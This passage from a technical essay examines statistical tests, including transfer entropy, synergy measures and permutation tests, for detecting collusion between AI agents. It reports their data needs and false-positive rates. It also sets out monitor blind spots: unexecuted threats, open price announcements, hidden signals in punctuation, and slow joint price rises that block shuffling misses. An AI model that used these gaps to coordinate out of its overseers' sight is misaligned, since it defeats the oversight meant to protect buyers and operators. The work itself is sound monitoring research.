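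The distinction changed the interpretation of one of Schreiber's examples, a recording of heart rate and breathing in a patient with sleep apnoea. Schreiber had found more transfer from heart to breath than from breath to heart. When Williams and Beer split the transfer entropy, the unique part was consistent with zero in both directions. The delayed mutual information between the signals therefore came only from shared information and the transfer entropy only from synergy, so positive values of the two measures did not confirm each other.

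### A coalition that pairwise tests miss

Take the exclusive-or market again, where A and B toss fair coins and C charges the high price only if theirs differ, but let C react one round late. The transfer entropy from A to C is then 0, and so is the transfer entropy from B to C. The joint transfer entropy treats A and B as a single source:

TE(A,B→C) = I(Cₜ₊₁; Aₜ,Bₜ | Cₜ)

This is 1 bit, because the two prices together determine C's next price. A monitor that tested every pair would find no link to C.

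Another way to find the coalition is conditional transfer entropy, which measures what A adds once B's past is also known:

TE(A→C|B) = I(Cₜ₊₁; Aₜ | Cₜ,Bₜ)

| C's rule | A→C | B→C | A→C given B | A and B jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A; B is independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy A; A and B always match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High if A and B differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single column is enough, because conditioning on B reveals the coalition but hides A's influence when A and B always match. Williams and Beer point out that observation alone cannot determine whether C follows A, B or both in that case. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) reports the same limits in tests of conditional transfer entropy on simulated systems. The measure detected two causes that acted synergistically but did not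 show whether their effects were synergistic or unique, and it failed when the causes were redundant.

Testing larger coalitions soon requires many more calculations. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, but there are 360 ways to choose two sources and a target, and 5,110 ways to choose a target and any group of the others as sources. *Bits from Biology* describes shortcuts that add one source at a time. They select the source with the largest or most significant transfer, condition on it, and search again.

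Such a search has no basis for selecting A or B if both coins are fair. If A instead charges the high price in 60% of rounds, the transfer entropy from B to C rises to 0.03 bits. Once the search has selected B, A contributes the other 0.97 bits. The search can therefore find this coalition only if an agent's behaviour is slightly biased and the monitor has enough data to detect a very small effect.

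### Information flow, prediction and cause

*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is misleading to describe transfer entropy as a flow of information from B to A, as researchers often do. When A switches price in response to B's high prices, B's price alone gives no information about A's next price. It provides 1 bit only once A's last price is known, and A's last price likewise provides 1 bit once B's is known. The bit therefore can't be attributed to B alone, and transfer entropy overstates the flow from B. Transfer entropy can also miss influence entirely, as it does when sellers copy each other.

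James and colleagues propose a stricter test based on cryptography. They count an intrinsic flow from B to A only if B's past and A's next price could be used to generate a secret key, a string of bits that an eavesdropper who sees A's past cannot work out. They compute an upper bound on this flow by considering every way of garbling A's past and taking the lowest mutual information between B's past and A's next price, conditional on the garbled version. The bound is 1 bit when A copies B's random price and 0 when A follows the switching rule, whereas transfer entropy is the same in both cases.

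A test of intrinsic information flow on the daily rises and falls of 252 stocks and the S&P 500 index from 2000 to 2008 found a significant flow from the index to 80 stocks, and none from any stock to the index. But the index is an average of stock prices, so it can affect a stock only through traders and programs that watch it. Intrinsic flow is a stricter measure than ordinary transfer entropy, but it still measures prediction. Later work found that it also gives more false positives from the same amount of data, which makes it worse for deciding whether a link exists. James and colleagues now recommend testing for a link with transfer entropy and using the intrinsic measure for the size of the flow.

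*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) distinguishes transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing B's state helps to predict A's, from causal measures, which have to show how much A's state would change if someone changed B's. It compares the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each turn on or off according to their own state and their two neighbours' states.

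The causal measure, based on setting cells' states by intervention, gave 0.523 bits from a cell to its right-hand neighbour. Transfer entropy with 16 past states of the target gave only 0.080 bits. Much of the automaton repeated a regular pattern, so a cell's own past predicted its next state even though its neighbours were helping to produce it. When Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on the target's other neighbour and used only one past state, they got 0.521 bits, almost the same as the causal measure.

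When intervention is impossible, they therefore recommend conditioning on all the target's other causes, and on only those of its past states that affect its next state. This is hard to apply to a language model that rereads the whole record before each move, since any earlier round could affect that move.

Transfer entropy also cannot detect an influence that never appears in the recorded behavior. Suppose A would cut its price for ten rounds if B ever undercut it. B knows this and never undercuts A. The record contains no undercutting and no punishment, so the transfer entropy from B to A is 0 even if the threat keeps prices high.

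### Common drivers, relays and public history

A common driver can produce transfer entropy between agents that have no contact. Suppose a public forecast of demand changes at random each round, and A's price follows it after one round and B's after two. B's next price then always matches A's current price, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, even though B never looks at A.

Transfer entropy can be positive between sellers who don't influence each other, even if they react to demand equally fast. Suppose demand stays high or low for a whole run, and each seller independently matches it in about 94.7% of rounds. With one round of history, the transfer entropy is about 0.09 bits in each direction, because A's last price gives extra information about the demand that B is following. Longer histories reduce the transfer entropy, since B's own prices gradually reveal the demand. A prompt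 that two agents share could have the same effect as the shared demand.

Transfer entropy from A to B can also be positive when the two have no direct contact. If A privately instructs a third, unobserved agent, which passes the instruction to B, A's past may predict B's next move. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) makes the general point that transfer entropy cannot separate direct from indirect influence without suitable conditioning. This limitation matters less for detecting collusion than for mapping a network, because two sellers who fix prices through a go-between are still colluding.

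The obvious repair for common drivers is to condition on the public history, Z:

TE(A→B|Z) = I(Bₜ₊₁; Aₜ | Bₜ,Zₜ)

The false link between the sellers who react at different speeds drops from 1 bit to 0 if Z includes the last two forecasts, but remains if Z includes only the latest one.

Conditioning can also remove real influence from the estimate, because agents may influence each other through public information. In a game studied in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026), each agent saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round, so an agent could affect the others only by changing that number. In one run, the transfer entropy between the two learning agents was about 0.1 bits in each direction. Conditioning on the number would remove any influence that passed through it. But both learners also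 received the number as input, so Papadopoulos and Psannis note that these positive results cannot be used to distinguish influence from shared input.

Janzing and colleagues show that when the public record contains a copy of A's signal, the mutual information conditional on that record is necessarily 0, however strongly the signal affects B. If A announces a price and B obeys, a monitor that conditions on the transcript will find no transfer from A to B, and so will miss price-fixing that happens in the open.

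Conditioning can also create a false link. Suppose A and B set their prices by separate coin tosses, but B decides one round ahead, and a public bulletin reports whether A's current price matches B's next one. Anyone who reads the bulletin can work out B's next price from A's current price. The transfer entropy from A to B, conditioned on the bulletin, is therefore 1 bit, although neither seller influences the other.

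A monitor should calculate transfer entropy with and without conditioning on the public history. If a link disappears after conditioning, the agents may have reacted to the same news or influenced each other in public, and their messages may show which. If the link remains, and the public history cannot have created it, something outside that history probably connects the agents. It could equally be a private channel or a shared prompt.

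## How much data do the estimates need?

Making these measures more discriminating, for example by including a longer history or a third agent, divides the data among more combinations of values. If two sellers each have two possible prices, there are only four combinations, and 1,000 rounds are plenty to estimate the mutual information between the sellers' prices. Transfer entropy with five rounds of history for each seller divides the same 1,000 rounds among 2,048 combinations. Having fewer rounds per combination makes the estimates noisier and biases them upwards, so agents with no link appear to share information.

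### Why counting overstates dependence

The simplest estimator, called the plug-in, counts how often each combination of actions occurs and puts those frequencies into the formula. Suppose two agents independently choose among ten equally likely actions for 200 rounds. Each of the 100 combinations should occur twice on average, but by chance about 13 never occur and others occur four or five times. The plug-in counts these chance departures as dependence between the agents. Surpluses and shortfalls both raise the estimated mutual information, so they don't cancel out.

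Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, trace the error to entropy. A small sample looks less varied than its source, so the plug-in underestimates the entropy of a variable with K possible values by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of samples. The joint entropy has the most possible values and therefore the largest error, and mutual information subtracts it. For independent variables, the errors combine to give

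bias ≈ (K_A − 1)(K_B − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 200 samples, ten actions each give about 0.29 bits of spurious information, and two actions each give about 0.004.

The formula assumes that every possible combination occurs many times, which requires a lot of data. In a simulation of neurons with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that the bias became negligible only at about 32 trials per response, or 8,192 trials for each stimulus.

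### Correcting the counts

The pair test that Riedl and Rosas describe uses two agents' current states to predict both agents' next states. If each agent has two possible states, the pair has four possible joint states at each step. With ten observations, the formula gives a bias of 9/(20 ln 2), or about 0.65 bits. This is only a rough estimate, because there are 16 combinations of current and next joint states, more than the number of observations. If the states are equally likely and the observations independent, the exact bias is 0.69 bits, about a third of the 2 bits that a perfect link would give.

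The table compares some common corrections. The "no link" column gives the average estimate for independent agents. The "perfect link" column gives the estimate when the current state fully determines the next one and the ten observations are spread as evenly as possible over the four states.

| Estimate from ten observations | No link | Perfect link |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 2 |
| Plug-in | 0.69 | 1.97 |
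| Miller–Madow, observed combinations | 0.62 | 2.19 |
| Miller–Madow, all 16 combinations | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| Jeffreys | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each entropy estimate, where K is the number of outcomes and N is the number of observations. The monitor must decide whether K includes only the outcomes observed or all that could occur. In ten observations, independent agents will show on average only 7.6 of the 16 combinations. Counting only those removes very little of the bias. Counting all 16 removes nearly all of it, but subtracts the same amount from the estimate for perfectly linked agents, which can produce only four combinations.

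The Jeffreys correction adds half an observation to the count for every combination before the calculation. Here, this adds eight imaginary observations to the ten real ones. They pull the frequencies towards independence, which suppresses false links but also removes most of the measured strength of a real one.

Two other methods estimate the bias from the data. Quadratic extrapolation repeats the calculation on halves and quarters of the record, fits a curve in 1/N, and reads off the value for unlimited data. It works only if the bias already shrinks smoothly as N grows. Shuffle subtraction shuffles the target, measures the information that remains, and subtracts it from the original estimate. It assumes that the bias is the same with and without a link.

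Testing only whether a link exists may not need a bias correction. The permutation test already compares the record with shuffled copies that have a similar bias, and Ince and colleagues note that the plug-in estimator detects dependence more often than corrected estimators because corrections add variance. Corrections matter when measuring how strong a link is or comparing quantities with different biases.

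### Bias in transfer entropy

Transfer entropy has a larger bias because it estimates a separate mutual information for each possible past of the target. With two actions and three rounds of history for each agent, there are eight possible pasts. The formula gives a bias of about 0.4 bits with 100 rounds and 0.04 bits with 1,000. Kirkley (2025) simulated series with these settings in *Transfer entropy for finite data*. When there was little real link between the series, the plug-in estimate was about 0.35 of its maximum at 100 steps and 0.05 at 1,000.

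Kirkley's remedy treats the estimate as a problem of sending data. Suppose Alice wants to send B's moves to Bob, who already knows both agents' pasts. A's past may let her use fewer bits, but she must first send Bob a table of how often each move follows each combination of pasts. The corrected transfer entropy subtracts the bits needed to send that table. If the table takes more bits than it saves, the result is negative and the monitor has no evidence of a link.

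The corrected measure doesn't require shuffling the data or choosing a significance level. Kirkley applied it to hourly air-quality readings from 18 stations in Hong Kong. The ordinary permutation test found 93 links at the 5% level and 32 after adjustment for the number of tests, and the corrected measure was more conservative than either version of the test.

### Nearest neighbours

Counting requires categories, but many records contain continuous values, such as response times or internal activations. The standard estimator for these comes from Kraskov and colleagues and is often called KSG. It works as follows:

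1. For each observation, find its k-th nearest neighbour, where distance means the larger of the gap in A and the gap in B.
2. Count how many observations lie closer than that distance in A alone (n_A) and in B alone (n_B).
3. Average over all observations:

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average[ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. If A and B are dependent, observations that are close in A tend to be close in B. The neighbour is then nearby, so n_A and n_B are small and the estimate is high.

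Nearest-neighbour estimation assumes that observations are spread roughly evenly within each small neighbourhood. This assumption fails when the variables are so strongly related that the data lie along a thin curve, and in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbour is far away. It also fails when values repeat. If two agents each chose between two prices, many observations would be at distance zero from each other. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous* (2024) adapts nearest-neighbour estimation to a discrete target with continuous sources, which would suit a monitor that predicts a yes-or-no action from activations. Papadopoulos and Psannis note that researchers have not agreed on an estimator of partial information decomposition for fully continuous data.

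### Neural estimators and the benchmarks

Neural estimators such as MINE train a network, called a critic, to give high scores to real pairs of A and B and low scores to shuffled pairs. For any critic T,

I(A;B) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

where E is an average over real or shuffled pairs. Training looks for the critic with the highest right-hand side. The inequality holds for exact averages, but a sample can miss the rare shuffled pairs with enormous scores that dominate the second one. The estimate is then too high. If the network is too weak or the training poor, it is too low.

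*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares nearest-neighbour methods, critic-based methods such as MINE, and a diffusion-based method called MINDE. Its main synthetic test uses 11 levels of mutual information from 0 to 10 nats, one to three dimensions, and ten runs per setting.

No method was the most accurate in every case. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics and needed less computation. KSG did best with one neighbour (k = 1), where its average error on correlated normal variables was 1.80 nats, compared with 2.85 with twenty. With one-dimensional variables, the critics' average errors fell from 1.90–3.16 nats at 100 samples to 1.07–1.67 at 10,000. The errors remained large because the critics' estimates could not reach the highest mutual information values. When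 the mutual information was low, critics were accurate with as few as 500 samples.

MINDE performed best when mutual information was high, but it was the least efficient with small samples and tended to overestimate. That makes it particularly risky for a monitor with only a few hundred rounds of data, because overestimates lead to false accusations.

### The logarithmic limit

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N independent samples, provided the bound is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. With 50 or more samples, the computed bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, however much information the variables share.

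The proof uses the fact that mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one. If a variable has so many rare values that none appears twice in a sample of size N, another variable with only a few times N² possible values would produce the same pattern of repeats. The second variable's entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, so a correct bound for it cannot exceed that amount. Because the samples do not distinguish the two variables, the method cannot give a higher bound for the first. The argument extends to continuous variables because binning them finely enough recovers their mutual information.

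With 200 samples, the most mutual information that can be certified is about 15.6 nats, or 22 bits. This limit is irrelevant to two sellers with two prices each, since their mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit. It matters for long messages, because certifying that two streams of text share 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original analysis of MINE, which had claimed that far fewer samples would be enough.

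The theorem does not prevent a monitor from showing that some dependence exists, and it does not apply to methods that assume something about the distribution or give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose a method that gives up the guarantee. It trains one model to predict B without A and another to predict B from A, then estimates the mutual information as the difference between their average prediction losses. This suits text, because language models already assign a probability to each next word. But the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

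### Synergy has the largest bias

Synergy takes more data to estimate than redundancy because it depends on both sources and the target jointly, while redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N samples, R possible values per source and S for the target, the bias of synergy scales as S × R²/N and that of redundancy at most as S × R/N. With three sources, the bias of synergy scales as S × R³/N. The paper confirms this pattern for the I_min, MMI and Bertschinger definitions.

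In the ten-observation example, the plug-in estimate of synergy minus redundancy for independent agents averages 0.13 bits, although the true difference is 0. This holds for any definition of synergy and redundancy. Noise alone therefore makes the agents look more synergistic than redundant.

Lorenz and colleagues found that corrections work well when N exceeds 4 × S × R². With S = 4 and R = 2, the example would need more than 64 observations. The best correction in their simulations was a weighted mix of quadratic extrapolation and shuffle subtraction, two methods whose remaining errors tend to have opposite signs. With 512 samples, it gave accurate estimates for variables with up to six values, while the plug-in estimator was accurate only up to two.

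The corrections were also tested on recordings of pairs of neurons from mice and a monkey. All three datasets met the sample-size rule, yet the uncorrected (plug-in) estimates of synergy were too high by about 60%, 200% and 800% of the corrected value. In two of the datasets, they also wrongly showed more synergy than redundancy. An uncorrected synergy estimate from a short run of AI agents is therefore weak evidence of coordination on its own.

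Assuming a Gaussian distribution reduces the amount of data needed, because the monitor has to estimate only variances and covariances. Even so, *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, 2026) reports large biases in estimates from brain scans with roughly 9,000 images per person and about 3,000 measurement points. Correcting for bias lowered the average synergy from 73.4 to 23.6 bits. When the data were shuffled to remove any link, the uncorrected estimate of joint information was still about 127 bits. A monitor that uses a language model's internal activations would work with similar numbers of dimensions.

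The Gaussian assumption can also hide synergy. In the exclusive-or market, every pair of prices is independent, so all the covariances are zero and a Gaussian estimate finds no synergy. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, show that the problem is general. They generated data with complex dependencies and fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions. The models matched the original means and covariances to within 1% on average but underestimated synergy, and the underestimate grew with the number of variables.

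### Larger groups

O-information avoids the choice of a synergy measure but not the bias. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, simulated three independent variables and found a severe bias towards synergy when there were fewer samples than joint states. They derived a correction from Miller–Madow. For three independent agents with K equally likely actions each, it simplifies to a spurious synergy of

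(K − 1)³ / (2N ln 2) bits

With 200 rounds and four actions, the formula gives a bias of about 0.1 bits. With ten actions, there are 1,000 joint states and the formula is no longer reliable. Gehlen and colleagues found that the correction removes only part of the bias, so they still recommend simulating independent systems for comparison.

Adding agents increases the bias more than adding actions does, because each new agent multiplies the number of joint states. With two equally likely actions per agent and 10,000 observed rounds, the same correction gives about 0.002 bits of spurious synergy for five independent agents and 0.22 bits for ten. Analysing pairs or triplets keeps the bias small but misses coordination that involves more agents at once.

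### What coarse binning hides

A monitor can reduce the bias by sorting values into fewer bins, such as "high" and "low". Binning can never increase the true mutual information, but it can remove all of it. Suppose seller A picks at random from $10.00, $10.01, $20.00 and $20.01, and seller B charges a high price when A's price ends in 1 and a low price otherwise. The mutual information between their prices is 1 bit, but it drops to 0 if the monitor sorts A's prices into high and low, because B's price doesn't depend on A's bin.

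Coarse bins can also create a false link from B to A in transfer entropy. They discard details of A's past that help predict A's next move. If both agents responded to the same events, B's past may contain some of those details.

It is therefore worth trying several bin sizes, with surrogate data for each. If a link appears at only one setting, chance is a likely explanation, unless the monitor chose that setting in advance for a good reason. More rounds help only if the agents behave consistently throughout the record, which they usually don't while still learning.

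### Messages in natural language

Free text is the extreme case of too many categories. Suppose a monitor has 200 messages from A, all different, and B's yes-or-no response to each. Because each message occurs only once, it appears to determine B's response perfectly. If B says yes half the time, the plug-in estimate of mutual information is 1 bit. Shuffling the responses leaves the estimate at 1 bit, so the permutation test cannot detect any dependence, even if B obeys A every time.

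The monitor must first reduce each message to a few variables, such as its topic, its length, or whether it mentions a price. A realistic record can support only a few labels under the rule from Lorenz and colleagues. The table gives the number of observations needed to measure synergy when the sources are the labels of two agents' current messages.

| Labels per message | Target: one yes-or-no action | Target: both agents' next labels |
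|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 72 | 324 |
| 4 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 512 | 16,384 |

These figures are probably optimistic for conversations, because the rule comes from simulations with separate trials, whereas successive messages often repeat each other.

Estimating a single link between one agent's messages and another's actions may take less data. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) presents a Bayesian estimator for cases where one variable has many values and the other has few. The estimate is based on whether the same response tends to follow each time one of the few repeated messages occurs. The method therefore still needs some repeats, and long messages rarely repeat unless the monitor groups similar ones.

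Another option is to use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or image. Foresti and colleagues found raw pixels from one image dataset too difficult, so they converted the pictures to embeddings with a trained network, and KSG then worked extremely well. But they had built the link from the type of object in each picture, which the network had learned to recognise. A hidden signal in a message could instead depend on punctuation or word order that an embedding largely ignores.

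Reducing messages to labels has the same weakness, so a monitor that finds no link between topics and actions has learned little about the rest of the text. Searching through many features, like testing many pairs of agents, also produces more false alarms, so the monitor should check any promising feature on messages not used in the search.

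## How often do the tests flag learning agents that never met?

An ordinary permutation test flags nearly all pairs of agents that never met if the record covers the period when they were learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis computed transfer entropy between agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced each other. The test flagged 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, although its false-positive rate was set to 5%.

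### Two games and 2,000 pairs

One game was a social dilemma in which every agent chose each round whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot benefited everyone, but each agent earned more by not contributing. The other was a coordination game in which agents moved along a corridor and their payoff depended on how many arrived together.

The agents used Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The agents also had to explore by acting at random. The chance of a random action started at 100%, shrank a little every round, and reached a floor of 2% after about 7,800 of the 12,000 rounds.

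Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. For each seed, they trained agents in six separate runs of each game, took one learner's actions from each run, and formed 20 ordered pairs. This gave 2,000 pairs per game. They computed each pair's transfer entropy with one round of history, then recomputed it for 200 shuffles of the source agent's actions. They flagged the pair if no more than nine shuffles scored as high as the real data. Because the paired agents came from separate runs, neither could influence the other, and every flag was a false positive.

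Neuroscientists have used a similar control. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) checked its method's false-positive rate on brain regions from different people.

### How drift looks like influence

The test failed because both agents' behaviour drifted. In the social dilemma, a learner acted at random in the early rounds and contributed in about half of them, but it contributed in about 1% of the last rounds.

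Suppose two sellers in separate markets, A and B, each charge the high price in 90% of rounds in the first half of a run and in 10% in the second half, and make every choice independently. Within either half, their prices are unrelated. But over the whole run they match in 82% of rounds, and the transfer entropy from B to A is about 0.09 bits. B's last price helps to predict A's next one because it indicates which half of the run they are in.

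Shuffling B's prices over the whole run spreads the high ones evenly across both halves, so they no longer indicate the time. The transfer entropy of the shuffled copies is therefore close to 0, and the real value of 0.09 bits looks highly significant. The test correctly detects that the two records are dependent, but they are dependent through time, and the monitor wanted to know whether one seller influences the other.

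Papadopoulos and Psannis reproduced the failure with independent coin tosses instead of agents. When the chance of heads fell from 50% to about 2%, following the exploration schedule, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs. It flagged 5.8% when they held the chance of heads constant at the same overall average. The test also flagged all 1,800 pairs in which one coin's chance of heads rose while the other's fell.

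A developer therefore can't solve the problem by giving each agent its own exploration schedule. The false-positive rate stayed at 100% when agents started from different exploration rates or reduced them at different speeds. Fixing exploration at 2% from the start lowered it to 23.5%, still far too high. For agents that learned with a neural network, the rate was 100% under the usual schedule and 44% with fixed exploration. Learning itself changes how an agent behaves. In a group, each learner must also adapt to others that are changing, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys this problem.

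Transfer entropy and plain mutual information both had a flag rate of 100%, even though transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past, which might be expected to absorb the drift. Conditioning on the actions of one or two other learners from separate runs also left the rate at 100%.

### More data and higher thresholds

Statisticians have known about this kind of error since 1926, when Udny Yule showed that unrelated series often have high "nonsense correlations". More data does not fix the problem. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. They measured dependence with distance correlation, which is zero only for independent variables. In their simulations, the distance correlation between two independent walks averaged about 0.5, whether the walks had 50 steps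 or 5,000. They also proved that the false positive rate of an ordinary permutation test approaches 1 as the walks get longer.

This mistake may have misled the many studies that reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track how valuable an animal expects each action to be. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) compared recordings of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex with action values from an unrelated, simulated learning task. The standard analysis classified 36% of the neurons as tracking those values, similar to the share reported for the striatum. Doubling the number of blocks in the task didn't reduce the error.

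Ignoring small values of transfer entropy doesn't work well either. In the social dilemma, the false positives had a median of 0.012 bits and a maximum of 0.018. A cutoff high enough to remove all of them would also discard 21.7% of the real links in a group of agents that did play together, whereas leaving out the early rounds missed only 7 of 600 such links. A cutoff works poorly because drift raises the scores of unconnected pairs until they overlap with those of connected ones.

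### Four attempted repairs

Papadopoulos and Psannis tried four main repairs on pairs that had never met.

*Dropping the early phase* means analysing only the last 4,000 rounds, when exploration has reached its floor.

*A circular time shift* moves B's whole record of actions forward by a random number of rounds and wraps the end around to the beginning. Unlike an ordinary shuffle, this preserves B's habits, such as charging the same price several times in a row.

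*Conditioning on training time* divides the run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and adds the block number to the variables that transfer entropy conditions on. It also shuffles the surrogates within each block.

*Block shuffling* does not change the transfer entropy formula. It uses the same blocks only to make the surrogates, by shuffling B's actions within each block.

The table gives the false-positive rates. The social dilemma in the main experiment had one learner playing against an agent that never contributed, while the coordination game had four learners. Papadopoulos and Psannis therefore also ran the social dilemma with four learners, to separate the effect of the game from the effect of the number of learners.

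| Method | Social dilemma, one learner | Coordination game, four learners | Social dilemma, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle, whole run | 100% | 99.95% | not reported |
| Circular time shift | 100% | 98.2% | not reported |
| Dropping the early phase | 3.05% | 11.8% | 8.20% |
| Conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |
| Block shuffling | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |

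The time shift fails because it matches B's early, exploratory rounds with A's later, settled ones. The drifts no longer line up, so the surrogates again score lower than the real data. Harris (2020) proved in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* that a version without wrapping keeps false positives at or below the chosen rate if at least one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. In his example, two independent series each kept their current state for several steps at a time. An ordinary test usually gave a false positive, but the shift test did so in only 10 of 1,000 simulations. A monitor could therefore use this version on agents with strong habits if at least one of them has stopped changing.

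Block shuffling works because B's behaviour hardly changes within a block. In the two-seller example, the monitor would shuffle B's prices separately in each half of the run. B would still charge the high price in 90% of the early rounds and 10% of the late ones, so the shuffled copies would also have a transfer entropy of about 0.09 bits and the real value would no longer stand out.

The idea is old. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) notes that surrogates for drifting data must preserve the local mean and variance. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes earlier methods that randomise each stationary segment separately, or shuffle only over short distances to keep the trend. Papadopoulos and Psannis add a measurement of how well block shuffling works on learning agents when the right answer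 is known.

Conditioning on training time works less well in the coordination game, probably because much of the drift there doesn't come from the exploration schedule. Dropping the early phase has a similar weakness, because even in the last 4,000 rounds only 57% of the coordination-game records were stationary by a standard test, compared with 96% in the one-learner social dilemma.

Another common fix is to analyse the changes between successive actions instead of the actions themselves. In a smaller test of 200 pairs, this gave a false-positive rate of 5%. But the test then measures whether changes in B's behaviour predict changes in A's, which is a different question.

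### Four learners defeat every repair

With four learners in the social dilemma, the three repairs that had worked at least partly all produced too many false positives. Dropping the early phase gave the lowest rate, 8.20%, but its advantage over block shuffling could be due to chance. Conditioning on training time was clearly worse than both.

With the early phase excluded, going from one learner to four in the same game raised the false-positive rate from 3.05% to 8.20%, so most of the apparent difference between the two games came from the number of learners. Papadopoulos and Psannis did not identify what keeps the rate high in the larger groups.

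A rate of 9.8% is much lower than 100%, but it is still about twice the rate the monitor chose. In a market of 100 unconnected bidders, testing every pair would produce about 485 false alarms instead of about 250.

### Finding real links

A test that never flagged anything would have no false positives, so Papadopoulos and Psannis also checked whether the repaired tests could detect a real link. They replaced a random share of A's actions with copies of B's previous action in the records of pairs that had never met. The table gives the share of pairs flagged in the social dilemma, with 200 pairs in each row.

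| Share of A's actions copied from B | Ordinary shuffle, whole run | Dropping the early phase | Conditioning on training time | Block shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no link) | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 16% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

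The ordinary shuffle finds every real link, but only because it flags everything.

Block shuffling was the most sensitive of the repaired tests. When A copied 4% of its actions, block shuffling found 82.5% of the links, compared with 58.0% for conditioning on training time. In the coordination game, the figures were 89.0% and 61.0%. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same rounds. Comparing them with dropping the early phase is less fair, because that method analyses fewer rounds, and the agents' actions hardly vary in those rounds.

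Even block shuffling missed most links in 12,000 rounds of data when A copied only one action in fifty. The test could easily miss two agents that coordinate only on rare, important decisions, so a negative result is weak evidence that agents are independent.

### Slow influence and fast drift

Block shuffling is less sensitive when the influence is slow. Papadopoulos and Psannis showed this in a social dilemma with two learners and three programmed agents. The programmed agents ignored everything they observed and gradually contributed less often, but they could influence the learners through the public count of contributors.

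In this single run, an ordinary shuffle again flagged 100% of the pairs of programmed agents, although these agents had no influence on each other. Dropping the early phase lowered that to 3.5%, and block shuffling lowered it to 6.7%. The programmed agents did influence the learners, and the test detected 57.5% of those links with the early phase dropped but only 43.2% with block shuffling. This influence came mainly from the programmed agents' slow decline. Block shuffling preserves slow changes in the surrogates, so it treats that influence as part of the background.

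This is a serious weakness for detecting price-fixing. If two sellers raised their prices together over thousands of rounds, each responding to the other's slow increase, their surrogates would contain nearly the same increase, so block shuffling might miss the collusion. Dropping the early rounds would not be safe either, because the increase might be over by the time the analysis began.

Drift that is too fast causes the opposite error. When Papadopoulos and Psannis simulated independent series whose behaviour changed noticeably within each block, the false-positive rate of block shuffling rose from 6.5% to 31.75%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein describe a similar failure of a method that an earlier study used to correct for drift. The method shuffled neurons' activity within blocks of the task, but it still misclassified unrelated neurons because it could not remove all of the slow variation.

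The block length therefore has to suit the speed of the drift. A suitable length was easy to find in the social dilemma, where anything from 16 to 256 blocks brought the false-positive rate close to 5%, compared with 78% for four blocks and 16.5% for eight. Someone who doesn't know how fast the monitored agents change can't tell which block lengths are suitable.

### Borrowing partners from other runs

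Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein addressed this by comparing each neuron with the action values from many other sessions. They counted a neuron as tracking a value only if it matched the values from its own session unusually well. When they reanalysed recordings from rat basal ganglia this way, the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

For AI agents, the equivalent is the surrogate already suggested for synergy, which pairs A's record from one run with B's from another. It preserves drift as well as habits, so the monitor doesn't need to choose a block length or know what causes the drift. However, it requires many runs of the same task under the same conditions.

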